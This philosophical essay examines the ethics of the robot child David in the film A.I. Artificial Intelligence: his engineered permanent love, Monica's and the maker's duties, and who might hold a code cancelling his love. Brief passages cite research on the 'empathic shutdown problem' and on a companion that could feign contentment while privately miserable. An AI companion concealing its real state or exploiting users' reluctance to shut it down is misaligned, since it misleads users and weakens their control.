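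Petersen uses this argument to defend making the laundry robot. Before the robot had its desires, there was no robot for anyone to harm, and pressing the button for a sculptor instead would have produced somebody else. He admits that this reasoning has strange results. In the fairy tale, the miller's daughter promises Rumpelstiltskin her first child. Without that promise, she would never have married the king and the child would never have been born. If the child would rather live with Rumpelstiltskin than not live at all, her promise seems to have harmed no one.

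The same defence could work for Hobby. If he had designed a child who could fall out of love with its parents, the company would have built a different robot, and David would not exist. If David's life is worth having, as it surely would be if Monica loved him until they both died, the design has not made him worse off. So if an act can wrong people only by making them worse off, Hobby has not wronged him.

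Bales rejects the last step. He imagines a husband who changes his wife's restaurant order while she is in the restroom because he thinks she should eat something healthier. This can be wrong even if she is no worse off. He also discusses Gregory Kavka's example of a couple who have a child in order to sell it into slavery. They act wrongly even if the child would rather be a slave than never have existed. Schwitzgebel adds the example of parents who have a child planning to give it a happy life until it is nine and then kill it painlessly, to save money for other things.

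These parents can't excuse themselves by saying that the child owes them its life. But it is wrong to kill or enslave a child however it came to be born, so the examples don't clearly show that creating the child wronged it. Nobody has to do anything further to take David's freedom away. Bales also draws on an account by the philosopher Doran Smolkin that fits David more closely. On this account, you wrong someone by creating them if you cause them to live without some of the central goods that flourishing requires. David can't grow up or let go of his mother, and Cybertronics left these abilities out on purpose. He can complain about that without claiming that he would have been better off as somebody else.

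Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that having made artificial beings doesn't reduce what we owe them, and probably increases it. This seems right, since we usually expect more of a child's parents than of strangers.

### A freer child

Even if David has no complaint, Cybertronics might be to blame for building him instead of someone better off. Parfit thought that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than the others would have been. The girl should therefore wait to have a child, even though waiting benefits no particular child. Petersen accepts this principle for his person-making machine. If you can make only one person, it may be wrong to make the launderer instead of a sculptor with a better life. But if you can make both, he thinks you may add the launderer. Otherwise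 it would be wrong to add any life that wasn't ideal, and we would have to prevent as many animal births as we could.

The Swintons took in one robot child, and most couples would probably do the same. Each David therefore tends to take the place of a child the family could have had instead, one who was able to stop loving them, so Cybertronics is choosing which of the two to build. The company could escape blame if it didn't know how to build the freer child, but Hobby never explains why the love has to be permanent. It might also escape blame if couples would buy only a child who could never stop loving them, because David would then add a life without displacing another child.

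### Imprinting a child who already exists

The non-identity problem applies to David's design but not so easily to his imprinting. He spent some time in the Swintons' house before Monica read him the code. When Martin later asks for his earliest memory, David describes a bird with big wings, apparently the statue at Cybertronics. The boy who loves Monica therefore seems to be the same one who arrived with Henry, and he would have gone on existing if she had not read the code.

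Petersen's defence doesn't cover David's love for Monica, because he defends only desires that a person has from the start. He doesn't clearly condemn it either. He objects to giving people desires that go against their existing will, and David had no wish to avoid loving Monica.

A defender of the imprinting could say that David wasn't yet a person when it happened. Hobby expects love to give a robot dreams and an inner world, so perhaps Monica finished making David when she read the code. Petersen argues that a robot isn't identical to its body, since otherwise we would harm someone by dismantling a body that had never been programmed. But David already had a program when he arrived and could hold a conversation, so he seems to have been someone already, though perhaps less of a person than he became.

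The imprinting may also have been good for David. If Monica had loved him all her life, it might have been the best thing that ever happened to him. But Bales's restaurant example suggests that he could still have been wronged. The wife in that example has a complaint because her husband made a decision that was hers to make, even though it affected only her dinner. Monica changed what David would want for the rest of his existence, and told him only that the words wouldn't make any sense. He is too young to make such a decision himself, but that is a reason to wait until he can, and Cybertronics designed him so that he would never be able to make it.

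### Habermas on irreversible choices

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas raised a similar worry about human children in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), which considers parents who might one day choose their children's genes. A girl whose parents push her into music can argue with them, give up the piano and decide for herself what to make of her upbringing. If her parents instead chose her genes to make her musical, she can't argue with the decision or reverse it. Habermas feared that she might not see herself as the author of her own life, or as the equal of the people who designed her. He made an exception for preventing serious disease, because parents can reasonably assume that the child would agree.

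Habermas thought that people can regard themselves as free partly because nobody else decided what they would be like at the start. This part of his argument doesn't apply well to David, because there was no natural David for Hobby to interfere with. Petersen makes a similar point about Aristotle. There may be a way that humans are meant to be, but robots have no nature before somebody designs them. If having a designer were enough to wrong someone, every robot child who was a person would be wronged, even one free to change its mind about everything.

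Habermas's point about being unable to answer back does apply to David, since it requires only that someone must live with another person's choice and can never revise it. If a company gave a robot child strong initial affections that it could outgrow, that would be more like an upbringing. David can no more argue with the imprinting code than the girl can argue with her genes, even though the imprinting looks like part of an upbringing because Monica does it by talking to him.

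Cybertronics might appeal to the exception for treatments that the child would agree to. David never wishes that he didn't love Monica, so he would presumably approve of what the company did. But his approval would come from the imprinting. If a hypnotist made you grateful for being hypnotised, your gratitude wouldn't show that the hypnotist was right to hypnotise you.

David also doesn't suffer from the damaged view of himself that Habermas feared. In Manhattan he is upset that he isn't unique, but he seems untroubled that somebody else chose what he would want. When he meets the man who made that choice, he asks whether the Blue Fairy is there too.

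## What Monica and the manufacturer owe David

At the opening meeting, one of Hobby's colleagues asks whether anyone can get a human being to love a robot back. Hobby replies that childless couples offer a new market. She tells him he hasn't answered her question and asks, if a robot could genuinely love a person, "what responsibility does that person hold ..." (captions, University of Auckland). Hobby agrees that this is the oldest moral question, then asks whether God didn't create Adam to love Him.

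God's creation of Adam is at most a precedent for making someone because you want his love, and it doesn't follow that the maker owes him nothing. In Genesis, God gives Adam a garden to live in and makes Eve because it isn't good for him to be alone. He makes the couple clothes before He expels them. Adam could also disobey. As Christianity Today points out, Christians have argued for centuries that God gave people free will because He wanted children who would love Him, not robots.

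The creature in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* uses the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. In a speech that Schwitzgebel and Garza quote at the start of their paper, he tells his maker "I ought to be thy Adam" and demands justice and affection because Frankenstein made him.

Hobby also changes the subject, because his colleague was asking about Monica's responsibility. God both made Adam and is the one Adam is supposed to love, but David is made by Hobby and loves Monica, who had no part in designing him.

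### How Monica becomes responsible

Monica doesn't ask for David. Martin's doctor tells Henry that Martin may be beyond science but that Monica "can still be reached", and Cybertronics picks Henry partly for his loyalty to the firm. Henry then brings David, the company's robot child, home to Monica, who has been unable to mourn for five years. If she had sent David back that week, she would not have wronged him.

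Imprinting David is different because Monica knows the terms, has had time to think, and admits that she isn't sure. Grief may explain why she goes ahead, but she understands what she is doing, and the risk falls mainly on him.

Monica's signature matters less to what she owes David than the words she reads to imprint him. The signature is a promise to Cybertronics and gives David nothing, so she would owe him just as much if Henry had forged it. The ban on resale begins only with the imprinting, so until then the company could have placed David with another family. When Monica reads the code, she makes herself the only person he will ever want and takes away his other chances of a home.

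### A parent's duty or an owner's

Monica may have parental obligations to David even though she didn't give birth to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* contrasts genetic accounts of parenthood, on which biology determines who a child's moral parents are, with intentional accounts, on which biology matters less. The philosopher Millum doubts that stretches of DNA could justify an obligation, and thinks a father's responsibility more likely comes from what he did. *Voluntarism and Adoption* uses adoption as a model to argue that people acquire parental obligations voluntarily. On this view, Monica looks like an adoptive mother.

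Monica's right to return David to be destroyed doesn't reduce her duties to him, though Cybertronics could reply that it meant she volunteered for less. An adoption agency couldn't reduce a couple's duties to a child by offering to kill him if they changed their minds. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that people who buy and "launch" an artificial being with a humanlike mind, or take one over from a previous caretaker, become responsible for its welfare much as its builders do. Launching is a good description of what Monica does. They add that the comparison to a parent and child fits best when the being couldn't manage without the person who launched it. David depends on Monica in this way for his happiness, though he needs no food.

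*The Ethics of Life as It Could Be* (Witkowski and Schwitzgebel, 2024) suggests that the makers of artificial life may have duties like a parent's to a child or an owner's to a pet. A dog is a useful comparison for David. Evolution and breeding have given dogs a devotion to people that looks unconditional. Unlike throwing out a computer, driving a dog to the woods and leaving it there is a betrayal.

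An owner's duties are not trivial either. Burgess-Jackson (1998) argues in *Doing Right by Our Animal Companions* that someone who takes an animal into their home becomes responsible for meeting its needs, even if the animal was a gift. When Henry calls David a toy, Monica replies that David is a gift Henry gave her. According to Norlock's *The Moral Implications of Avoiding Dependency Relations with Companion Animals*, the philosopher Jean Harvey goes further and holds that people owe their animals "loving interaction". So Monica can't justify leaving David in the forest by saying that she was only his owner.

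Monica's duty to David is closer to a parent's than to a pet owner's. If a family's dog nearly killed their son, most people would let them give it away or have a vet put it down. If a boy nearly killed his brother, the parents might send him to live elsewhere, but they couldn't have him put down. David is more like the boy in this respect, because he talks, makes plans and is afraid of dying. A dog can also usually settle with new owners, whereas Monica has made sure that David can't.

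### Whether anyone can owe David love

A parent who fed and housed a child but felt nothing for him would have left something out, and in David's case it would be nearly everything he wants. The philosopher S. Matthew Liao argues that human children have a right to be loved. Rainbolt (2016), in *The Right to Be Loved*, a review of Liao's book of the same name, sets out the argument:

1. Human beings have a right to the fundamental conditions for pursuing a good life.
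2. Children need love in order to become adults who can pursue one.
3. So children have a right to be loved.

For the second step, Liao relies on studies of children who received adequate care without love. Ferracioli's *The State's Duty to Ensure Children Are Loved* (2014) reports that these children fell ill more often, learned less well and failed to thrive. The philosopher Mhairi Cowden reviewed the same research and concluded that the damage came from losing a familiar adult, never having one, or having too little to see and do. If she is right, an attentive carer would be enough, whatever the carer felt. Liao's *Why Children Need to Be Loved* (2012) answered with further evidence. Whoever is right about human children, an attentive carer wouldn't be enough for David, because he wants Monica in particular to love him.

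A more basic objection is that nobody can love on command. People can't have a duty to do what they are unable to do, so if love isn't under our control, there can be no duty to love and no right to be loved. Liao can't answer this by requiring only loving behaviour, because he thinks the duty includes the emotion, as Metapsychology's *The Right to be Loved* explains.

Liao replies that we have more control over our emotions than the objection assumes. We can give ourselves reasons to feel something, as when someone in a bad mood at a friend's wedding reflects that it is a joyful occasion. We can also examine where a feeling comes from. Our contempt for a colleague may fade once we realise we are jealous of him. And we can put ourselves in situations that tend to produce the emotion, such as playing music that usually cheers us up.

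Rainbolt tried all three methods on his own infant sons and still couldn't love them until they were four or five months old. This is a good counterexample to the claim that parents have a duty to love their children at once. But he stayed and came to love them. Perhaps parents owe their children a serious attempt to love them, and shouldn't give up if it fails at first. Monica's agreement with Cybertronics let her give up.

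Courts can treat the absence of love as a wrong, though they can't produce love either. Ferracioli describes a Brazilian case in which a father had paid child support but shown his daughter no affection. The court ordered him to pay her R$200,000, about $87,000.

Liao's methods might work for a while with David and then stop working. An essay in Bright Lights Film Journal argues that parental love depends on a child's being mortal and vulnerable, and on his growing up. A mother reads her son *Pinocchio* partly so that he can read harder books by himself later. The essay suggests that if David stays at the same level forever, Monica would at some point find reading to him pointless. She does become fond of him, but she has to stay fond of him for fifty years.

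Liao's argument doesn't transfer easily to David. According to Rainbolt, Liao holds that any being with the physical basis for moral agency can have rights, which might include David, but he ties *human* rights to human biology, so even Spock from *Star Trek* couldn't have them. The second step of the argument is also a problem, because love matters in it because it helps children become adults, and David will never become one. Ferracioli's argument suits him better. She says that loving parents will make sacrifices for their child that morality alone wouldn't demand, and that their love is a large part of what gives the child's life meaning. David can benefit in both ways without growing up.

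But needing someone's love can't be enough to create a claim on that person. The Prindle Institute (2018) worries that if it were, Liao's reasoning would also give lonely adults a right to sex and love. Suppose a Cybertronics employee imprinted a thousand Davids on a woman who had never heard of them. They would all need her as much as David needs Monica, but she wouldn't owe any of them her love. Monica owes David an effort to love him because she knowingly created his need for her.

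### The choices after the pool accident

After Martin nearly drowns, his parents have to decide what to do with David. They could keep him, return him, abandon him or look for someone else to take him in.

| Choice | David | Martin | Monica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep him | Stays with his mother, in a house where Henry wants him gone | Might be hurt again | Has to watch both boys and oppose her husband |
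| Return him | Is destroyed | Is safe | Hands over a child who trusts her |
| Leave him in the forest | Loses her and may be caught | Is safe | Breaks her agreement and can't protect him |
| Find another home | Is safe but misses her | Is safe | Breaks her agreement and has to keep a secret |

Political Film Society's *Artificial Intelligence Coddles Parents Who Abuse Adopted Children*, by a reviewer who was adopted, blames Monica for letting Martin near the pool and says she adopted David out of a selfish wish for love. This is too hard on her, since Martin was at his own birthday party with adults close by. But the reviewer is right that David isn't to blame for the accident.

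David could still hurt someone without malice, because when he is frightened he grabs the nearest person and won't let go. At the Flesh Fair he clings to Joe so tightly that the staff can't separate them. Martin is convalescing and could easily drown. Even before the party, Henry argues that a robot made to love can probably hate as well. David never shows hatred of the family, but his attack on his double in Manhattan gives Henry's fear some support.

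Monica could have kept David for a while. The Swintons' house can lock its doors and windows to keep him in his room, and Monica uses this when she and Henry go out. She could have used the locks to keep the boys apart while she looked for a better solution. This wouldn't have worked for long, because David wants above all to be near his mother and would have been miserable behind a locked door.

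Monica could have asked a friend or relative to hide David, and visited him there. The contract requires the Swintons to return him to Cybertronics, but she breaks it anyway when she leaves him in the forest, and if she was willing to deceive the company, she could have done so to find him a home. The bond prevents David from loving another mother, but he could still have lived in someone else's house, though he would have hated it. Perhaps nobody would have agreed to take him, given how people feel about robots, but the film never shows Monica asking.

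Film Obsessive's *The Emotional Journey of A.I. Artificial Intelligence* considers whether leaving David was the more caring option but reaches no conclusion. The answer depends largely on what Monica could have known. She knew about Flesh Fairs, because she warns him about them, and she knew he didn't know how to look after himself. If she expected him to spend a few terrified days in the woods before a crowd tore him apart, returning him to Cybertronics might have been kinder, since the company might have destroyed him painlessly.

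David's own behavior is the best evidence against returning him to the factory to be destroyed. At the Flesh Fair, after he has lost Monica and seen other robots die, he begs to live. He gives up only later, in Manhattan, after he has found the copies of himself and lost hope of winning her back. Monica was right not to decide for him that a life without her was worse than no life. Abandoning him was probably kinder than having him destroyed, but she could have done it much more kindly. She gives him money and Teddy and tells him which way to go, but she gets him into the car by promising a day just for the two of them. Her last words are an apology for not telling him about the world, which Film Obsessive reads as an admission that she has failed him as a mother.

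### Hobby's hidden test

Hobby had no such dilemma. Soon after David escapes from the Flesh Fair, Hobby learns that his staff have traced David there and that he is in one piece, so the team probably didn't stand by while the showman threatened David with acid. But from then on they could have picked him up, and they stayed hidden to see where his "self-motivated reasoning" would take him.

Hobby's team watched David's search and also intervened in it. Hobby says he first heard about the Blue Fairy from Monica, so he knew what David was looking for. His team arranged for Dr Know to tell David that she existed in Manhattan, which Hobby calls their only intervention. This lie sent a desperate child across the water to a place from which, Joe warns him, many robots never return.

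Hobby might say that the test was worth it because it showed that David could form a plan nobody had given him. That is important to know about a being whose moral standing is in doubt, but it is also a reason to stop the test. The more clearly David showed that he had hopes of his own, the less excuse the team had for luring him with a false hope. People would expect a psychologist who found a lost child to take him somewhere safe, even if it would be interesting to see where he went next.

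The test also didn't establish whether families keep these children, which is what a buyer, or a David, would most need to know. In the only home trial the film shows, the couple's son nearly drowned and Monica left David in a forest. Cybertronics has boxed copies ready anyway, with a slogan that Bright Lights Film Journal records as "At Last A Love of Your Own". The essay suggests that the engineers should have worried about families rejecting David as seriously as transplant surgeons worry about bodies rejecting organs. They could have built a child who seemed to eat and sleep and who could mature. They could also have offered the parents counselling, but Monica gets only a sheet of code words and a form.

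Hobby then leaves David, who has just smashed one copy, alone beside the room where the others are.

### Maker and mother

Monica and Hobby failed David in different ways, so blaming one doesn't reduce the other's blame. Monica is responsible for binding him to her when she wasn't sure she would keep him, and for leaving him with nobody to protect him. She isn't much to blame for separating him from Martin. On Liao's account, a child's parents have the main duty to love it, and everyone else has a duty to help them. If Monica had a parent's role, Cybertronics should have been the first to help her, but under its contract she could only keep David or have him killed.

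Hobby is more to blame than Monica. He chose to make the love permanent, knew more than she did about what he was selling, and had a company to help him put things right. He couldn't give David a mother's love, but he could have brought him in from the road, told him the truth about the Blue Fairy, and asked Monica to visit. He could also have stopped the sale of the Davids in the boxes, since, as far as the film shows, nobody has yet read the code to them.

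## Whether David should be able to stop loving Monica

Cybertronics could still change the boxed Davids before it sells them, most obviously by adding a second set of code words that cancels the first. A family could then give up a robot child without having him destroyed, and Monica could have read the words to David in the forest instead of leaving him to search for her. Whether this would have made the design acceptable depends on what the words would do to David and who would have the right to say them.

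### A drug for ending love

In *If I Could Just Stop Loving You* (2013), Earp, Wudarczyk and colleagues asked when a human could rightly take a drug that weakens or ends love. They knew of no drug that could dissolve a long human attachment, but experiments on prairie voles suggested that one was possible. These small rodents form pairs, and a vole that loses its partner won't accept another, which makes it more like David than a gosling is. Females given a substance that blocks either oxytocin or dopamine mated without coming to prefer the male. Males that already had partners stopped guarding them and became more receptive to other females after a dopamine blocker reached one part of their brains.

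The paper's main example is Bonnie, a Canadian newlywed whose husband broke her finger and dislocated her shoulder several times. Part of her wanted to leave, but whenever he cried and apologised she fell in love with him again. Earp and colleagues think the case for a drug is strongest when four conditions hold:

1. The love is clearly harmful and needs to end one way or another.
2. The person would want the drug and consents to it.
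3. The drug helps the person follow their considered goals instead of a feeling that gets in the way.
4. The person may be psychologically unable to get over the love without it.

The fourth condition answers the objection that people should try ordinary remedies first, such as keeping away from the beloved or, as the Roman poet Ovid advised, dwelling on the beloved's faults. Earp and colleagues wonder whether the condition is too strict, since someone might be able to recover without the drug, but only after months of agony. Some philosophers would tell him to endure it because suffering brings understanding. Others reply that suffering sometimes just crushes people. Earp and colleagues don't say how much pain would justify the drug, but they expect Bonnie would have been justified in taking it long before the worst of the violence.

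Another objection is that people disagree about which loves are harmful. Many Americans in the 1950s would have wanted to cure interracial love, and some religious groups would still like to cure homosexual love. Earp and colleagues reply that in these cases the harm comes from prejudice, so the prejudice should change. They would still let a competent adult take the drug after careful thought, but rule out giving it to children.

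### How David fits the four conditions

David's love doesn't harm him while Monica keeps him, so there would have been no case for cancelling it then. After she abandons him, it makes him miserable and leads him into danger. Someone could object that prejudice against mecha is to blame for this, just as racism is to blame when interracial couples suffer for their love. A society that respected robots might have helped Monica keep David or find him another home, but he would still have longed for her after she died.

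David meets the fourth condition better than any human could. Distance doesn't weaken his love for Monica, even when he is at the bottom of the sea. Ovid's method of dwelling on a loved one's faults wouldn't work either, because when Monica leaves him in the forest, David goes through his own faults instead of hers.

David differs most from Bonnie on the third condition. She wants to leave her husband, but her love prevents her. David's love for Monica does not obstruct any of his goals. He wants to become a real boy so that she will take him back, and, in Frankfurt's terms, the desire that moves him is the one he wants to be moved by.

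He would also refuse to consent. If Monica had told him some words would stop him missing her, he would probably have begged her not to say them. He might have agreed if she had said it would make her happy, but then she would have been using his love to get rid of it. Patheos' *Designing Emotional Contraception* raises a similar worry about human patients. Most of the lovers in its examples wouldn't want the drug, at least at first, and friends and family might pressure them into taking it.

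Earp and colleagues think some refusals can be overridden. Someone in love with a cult leader may be so impaired that other people could step in for her own good, but only with very strong evidence that she couldn't decide for herself and was in serious danger. David has the judgement of a small child, and adults often override small children's refusals, for instance when a child doesn't want a vaccine.

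The ban on giving the drug to children seems to count against treating David. Earp and colleagues state it while discussing attempts to suppress a child's sexuality, and one good reason for it is that the child can decide after growing up. But David won't grow up, so waiting for his consent would mean leaving him as he is for as long as he lasts. Once Monica has gone for good, a trustworthy guardian could therefore have a strong case for treating him against his wishes. The guardian would still have to choose a treatment, and some might change David so much that little of him would be left to benefit.

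### What would be left of him

Cybertronics might restore David to the state he was in before Monica read the code. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) call this a checkpoint rollback in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, and worry that human users might keep resetting a companion to escape quarrels instead of learning to make up. A rollback would be much worse for David, who would lose every memory of being Monica's son, along with his friendship with Teddy. The boy who begged to go home would be gone, even though David would again be as he was when he first came home with Henry. This would be uncomfortably close to the destruction that Monica was trying to spare him.

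A more careful treatment would leave David's memories intact and remove only his love for Monica. He would still know that he had once adored her, much as a chick can remember the first object it imprinted on after becoming attached to a second. Since David seems to have existed before the imprinting, he could presumably survive losing its effects, as people survive falling out of love.

The French novelist Marcel Proust thought that ceasing to love someone involved a kind of death. He dreaded a future in which he would no longer even feel pain at losing the people he loved. Moller (2007), in *Love and Death*, shares the dread but finds it implausible that the self would die. For most people it is implausible, because a man who has stopped missing his wife still has his work, his children and his opinions. David has very little besides Monica. Without his love for her, he would still remember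 the forest and be able to talk about it, but he would have hardly any reason to do one thing rather than another.

If Hobby is right that love gives a robot an inner world, removing David's love might also remove much of his inner life. Drug treatment for human grief raises a milder version of this problem. In *Naltrexone treatment for prolonged grief disorder*, Gang, Kocsis and colleagues (2021) planned a trial of a drug that doctors already use for alcohol and opioid dependence, because they suspected that grief that doesn't ease works like an addiction. But *Prolonged grief disorder in ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR* warns that although the drug may reduce yearning for the dead, it will probably also make patients feel less close to living people. If ending David's love for Monica also ended his fondness for Teddy, he would be lonelier than before.

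People who get over a love in the ordinary way come to care about other things as it fades, and they can usually explain how one concern led to another. A code that cancelled David's love for Monica would remove his main concern in a few seconds and put nothing in its place, which would be closer to replacing him than to helping him recover.

Doctors might instead ease the pain and leave the love alone. Nautilus' *Show Me How to Say No to This* describes a therapy for people distressed by a breakup. In a 2018 study by Brunet and colleagues, more than 70 per cent of participants reported meaningful relief, and many said going over the memory had become like reading a novel. David might accept such a treatment, because he could go on loving Monica. It would do the least damage to who he is, but it wouldn't free him to do anything else. Even without distress, he might still sit in front of the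 statue for two thousand years, asking for the same thing.

### Fidelity or damage

Whether David needs a cure depends partly on whether there is anything wrong with never getting over a loss. Moller writes about how quickly most people recover. In one study he cites, nearly half of the participants who had lost a spouse didn't show even mild depression. In another, the bereaved had significantly more symptoms than a control group only at two months after the death. About a tenth of bereaved people become much happier. Moller grants that others never recover, and that losing a spouse sharply raises a person's own risk of dying.

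Moller doesn't conclude that the survivors never cared, since even people who would risk their lives for a husband or wife recover, just as academics soon recover from being refused a permanent job that meant a great deal to them. But he finds two reasons to regret the recovery. The first is that we matter less to the people who love us than we supposed. A baseball player whose team carries on happily without him wasn't very important to it, however warmly his teammates spoke of him. The second is that emotions help people perceive value, so someone who no longer feels a loss has partly stopped seeing how great it was.

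Moller imagines two species. The Super-resilient would make great sacrifices for their spouses, but are indifferent when a spouse dies. The Sub-resilient feel a spouse's death as keenly after fifty years as after half an hour. They are very unhappy and can't remarry, but they matter enormously to one another, and they think ordinary people are shallow. Moller doesn't recommend becoming like them, and he allows that our own resilience may be best on the whole, but he argues that we lose something by it.

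David is plainly one of the Sub-resilient. If Moller is right, David's grief should at least bring him the two goods that resilient people miss out on.

Monica is important to David in Moller's sense, since nobody can take her place, but it was his code that made her irreplaceable. If a baseball league forbade a team to replace its pitcher, the team's collapse after he left wouldn't show how well he had pitched. Besides, being irreplaceable to someone mostly benefits the person who is loved, and Monica doesn't want it.

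David also gets little of the insight. The Sub-resilient understand exactly what they have lost. David feels something like the full weight of his loss, but he doesn't understand that Monica has left for reasons he can't change or, when he wakes from the ice, that she is dead.

Aaron Smuts, in *Love and Death: The Problem of Resilience*, thinks Moller has misidentified what dismays us about recovering, which is that we will stop caring about the person we loved. David will never stop caring about Monica, and it is natural to admire this. But someone can keep caring about the dead and still be able to live without them. *Love, Grief, and Resilience* (2023) goes further and defends resilience against the philosophers who find it objectionable.

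The philosopher Berislav Marušić was surprised by how soon he recovered from his mother's death. In *The loss remains, so why does intense grief usually fade?*, he imagines designing a *Dungeons and Dragons* character. The character must be sensitive, or it won't have any friends, but also resilient, or it won't survive the next battle after a friend is killed. A sensible designer would therefore give it real grief that doesn't last. Hobby's mistake was to make David sensitive but not resilient.

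Marušić adds that grieving people can't see it this way, because their grief is about the person who died and not about their own need to carry on. A new widow might well refuse a pill that would make her stop minding. David's refusal would therefore be a normal response to loss, and it doesn't show that he would be worse off if he recovered. But he would give the same answer forever, which is abnormal. His inability to recover is damage that his makers built into him, even if his devotion may look like fidelity.

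### Who would hold the switch

Suppose Cybertronics could end David's love without destroying the rest of him. It would still have to decide who could use the cancelling code.

If David were the only one who could use the cancelling words, nobody could take his love away against his will. But he would not want to use them, so they would not have helped him when Monica abandoned him in the forest. He might also use them for a bad reason. Martin, who talked him into cutting Monica's hair, could have talked him into saying them.

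Monica knows David better than anyone at the company, and she knows whether she is going to keep him. If she had found another family for him, she might have used the code kindly. In the forest, it would have stopped him from missing her, but he would still have been a child alone at night with hunters about. *Chemical Breakups*, a later chapter on drugs for ending love, considers them only in combination with psychological and social support, and David would have had nobody but Teddy. Giving Monica a code would also make it easier for her to abandon him, and a worse mother could use it as a threat.

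Monica could already change her own side of the relationship, but the code would let her change David's too. The ordinary right to end a relationship doesn't clearly cover this, because a friend who loses interest in you changes only her own side of the friendship. Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, thinks people are allowed to do that partly because they have a stake in the relationship and bear the consequences of changing it.

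Lange's main concern is the company behind an AI companion. He argues that a relationship can support the expectations people have of friends and lovers only if it meets three conditions. What each party contributes must come from that party, no outsider may be able to change either one's behavior at will, and no outsider may be able to replace one of them while the relationship appears to continue. AI companions fail all three. In February 2023 the company Luka removed sexual role-play from its companion app Replika, and users found that partners they had known for months had become cold and distant. They could complain to the companion, but Luka had made the decision.

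Lange thinks it is wrong for a company to encourage people to form such a relationship while keeping the power to rewrite it from outside, even if the company never misuses that power. The companion seems to make commitments, but nobody in the relationship is bound by them. Users confide in it, but they can't confront the people who control what happens to their confidences. If a change feels like a betrayal, nobody in the relationship can apologise for it, and even if the company reverses the change, it is only making another decision about a product.

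If Cybertronics held David's cancelling code, Monica could wake up one morning to a polite boy who called her by her first name. She might ask what she had done, and he couldn't tell her. His promise to love her forever would have held only as long as company policy allowed. Lange makes no claims about what an AI companion is, and he is trying to protect the user. In David's case the company would wrong both Monica and David, and David more seriously, because it would be altering his mind.

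The permanent bond limits Cybertronics' control over David, an advantage its critics can easily miss. Lange describes a provider's control as the power to determine how a companion responds, to change this later, and to end the companion's existence. Cybertronics has already determined what David loves, and it destroys imprinted children that families return. It can't alter his love, but a cancelling code would give it that power too, which it could use for commercial reasons.

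The power to end David's love should probably belong to someone independent of both the family and the company, such as a court that appoints guardians for children. Lange recommends similar safeguards for AI companions, including independent review of updates that affect established relationships and advance notice of changes, but admits that they only partly make up for the missing accountability. A court could at least require evidence that Monica was gone for good and that someone was ready to take David in.

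### Other ways to build a robot child

Mourners do not need anyone's permission to recover. Cybertronics could likewise have designed David's attachment to Monica so that it could ease on its own. The company would then not have had to choose who could switch it off.

| Design | In the forest | When Monica dies | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love fades after a lasting loss | He grieves, then gradually recovers | He grieves, then gradually recovers | A long absence might look like a loss |
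| Love can pass to a new guardian | He is distressed, but another family can take him in | Someone else can become his parent | Families might pass him around |
| Love forms only through care | He may still be hurt, but he can become attached to others | He probably has other people to love | Buyers can't be sure he will love them |
| Love ends with the parent's life | He suffers just as he does in the film | He feels no grief | He takes her death like a stranger's |
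| Love is never installed | He has nobody to miss | He has nobody to miss | He may never love anyone |

Marušić's imaginary player would choose a design in which love fades. The difficulty with this design is deciding when someone is lost. While Monica is alive, David has the same reason to keep hoping that she had while Martin was in suspended animation. If David's love faded after a year apart and Monica spent two years in hospital, she would come home to a son who had got over her. A slow fade that reversed when she returned would reduce this risk.

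If David's love could pass to a new guardian, the company would have lost its excuse for destroying children whom families return. Knox and colleagues describe an "empathic shutdown problem," in which people can't bring themselves to turn off a companion they believe is dangerous. They also reprint the forest scene to illustrate how strongly a companion can make people want to protect it. Monica faces something like this problem because the company has offered her no way to return David alive. If a new owner could transfer David's love by reading out another name, as owners reassign robots in some other fiction, she would be overriding what he wanted. If he could instead come to love a second mother because she looked after him, nobody would need to override his wishes, and he could keep some of his love for Monica.

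The ability to stop loving comes naturally with love that forms only through care. Without code words, David would become attached over months to whoever fed his curiosity and put up with his questions. Monica could have changed her mind in the first weeks without doing him much harm. This design wouldn't have prevented the abandonment, and by the time Martin recovered, David might have loved her enough for being left in the forest to be terrible. But Joe, or the nanny who offered to look after him, could have become more than a companion on his way back to Monica.

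If David's love ended when Monica died, he would be spared grief but could still suffer if she rejected him. He would also become one of Moller's Super-resilient. If he were bringing her coffee when she died, he might put the cup down and take no further interest in her. Most people would find this disturbing, and a mother who knew it would happen might wonder how much his affection meant.

If Cybertronics had never installed the love, losing Monica couldn't have mattered to David. He could still have been warm, as Teddy shows. But if Hobby's theory of the inner world is right, a David without love might have no welfare at all. In that case, leaving the love out would not have made David's life better, because he would have been only a doll.

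An article in Bright Lights Film Journal describes a hypothetical improved model, David 2.0, which would stop working after twenty years, about as long as human children depend on their parents. It would have no off-switch, but it would shut down for good if nobody fed it. It could mature without limit, and the company might swap its body for an older one when it went off to college.

The essay's changes in David 2.0 are meant to make him easier for parents to love, not to give him a better life. A twenty-year lifespan would probably keep him from outliving Monica, but only because he would die young. If he needed food, he would have died in the forest unless somebody fed him, but Monica might not have left him there, because she could hardly have told herself that she was saving him. The ability to mature is the best of the changes. The essay suggests that a David who grew up might remain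 attached to his mother but would soon have many other needs and desires. Loving her would no longer be all he did, so he wouldn't need a way to stop loving her.

Knox and colleagues give similar advice about real AI companions. They recommend secure attachment, so that a companion encourages its user to see friends and doesn't protest when the user leaves. They also want relationships to have healthy endings, and suggest that a companion might grow more independent over time. Some Tamagotchis, a kind of virtual pet, grow up, find a partner and leave home without dying. It would have been much better if David could grow up and leave home too.

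Their advice needs care when applied to David, because they consider only harms to humans. A companion could satisfy a user by saying "enjoy your time with friends" while privately miserable. For David's sake, he would have to actually feel secure. They also suggest that a companion could want a dignified termination once its user no longer needed it. If the companion were a moral patient, it would be hard to distinguish from Schwitzgebel's example of the cow that wants to be eaten.

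They also recommend that, before releasing a companion, designers consider what moral status it will deserve and whether the benefits of the features that give it that status outweigh the drawbacks. Hobby presents his robots' inner world only as an advance, but it would also make it possible to wrong them.

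## The recreated Monica and the film's ending

Nobody in the film offers David a way to stop loving Monica. The future robots who find him in the ice try to satisfy his love instead, by bringing her back for a day.

### What the robots can restore

According to the film's captions at the University of Auckland, David asks the robots' figure of the Blue Fairy to make him a real boy so that Monica will love him and let him stay with her. The Blue Fairy can't do that. When David learns that Monica is dead, the Blue Fairy offers to bring back other people from his time whenever he is lonely, and he asks why she can't bring back Monica.

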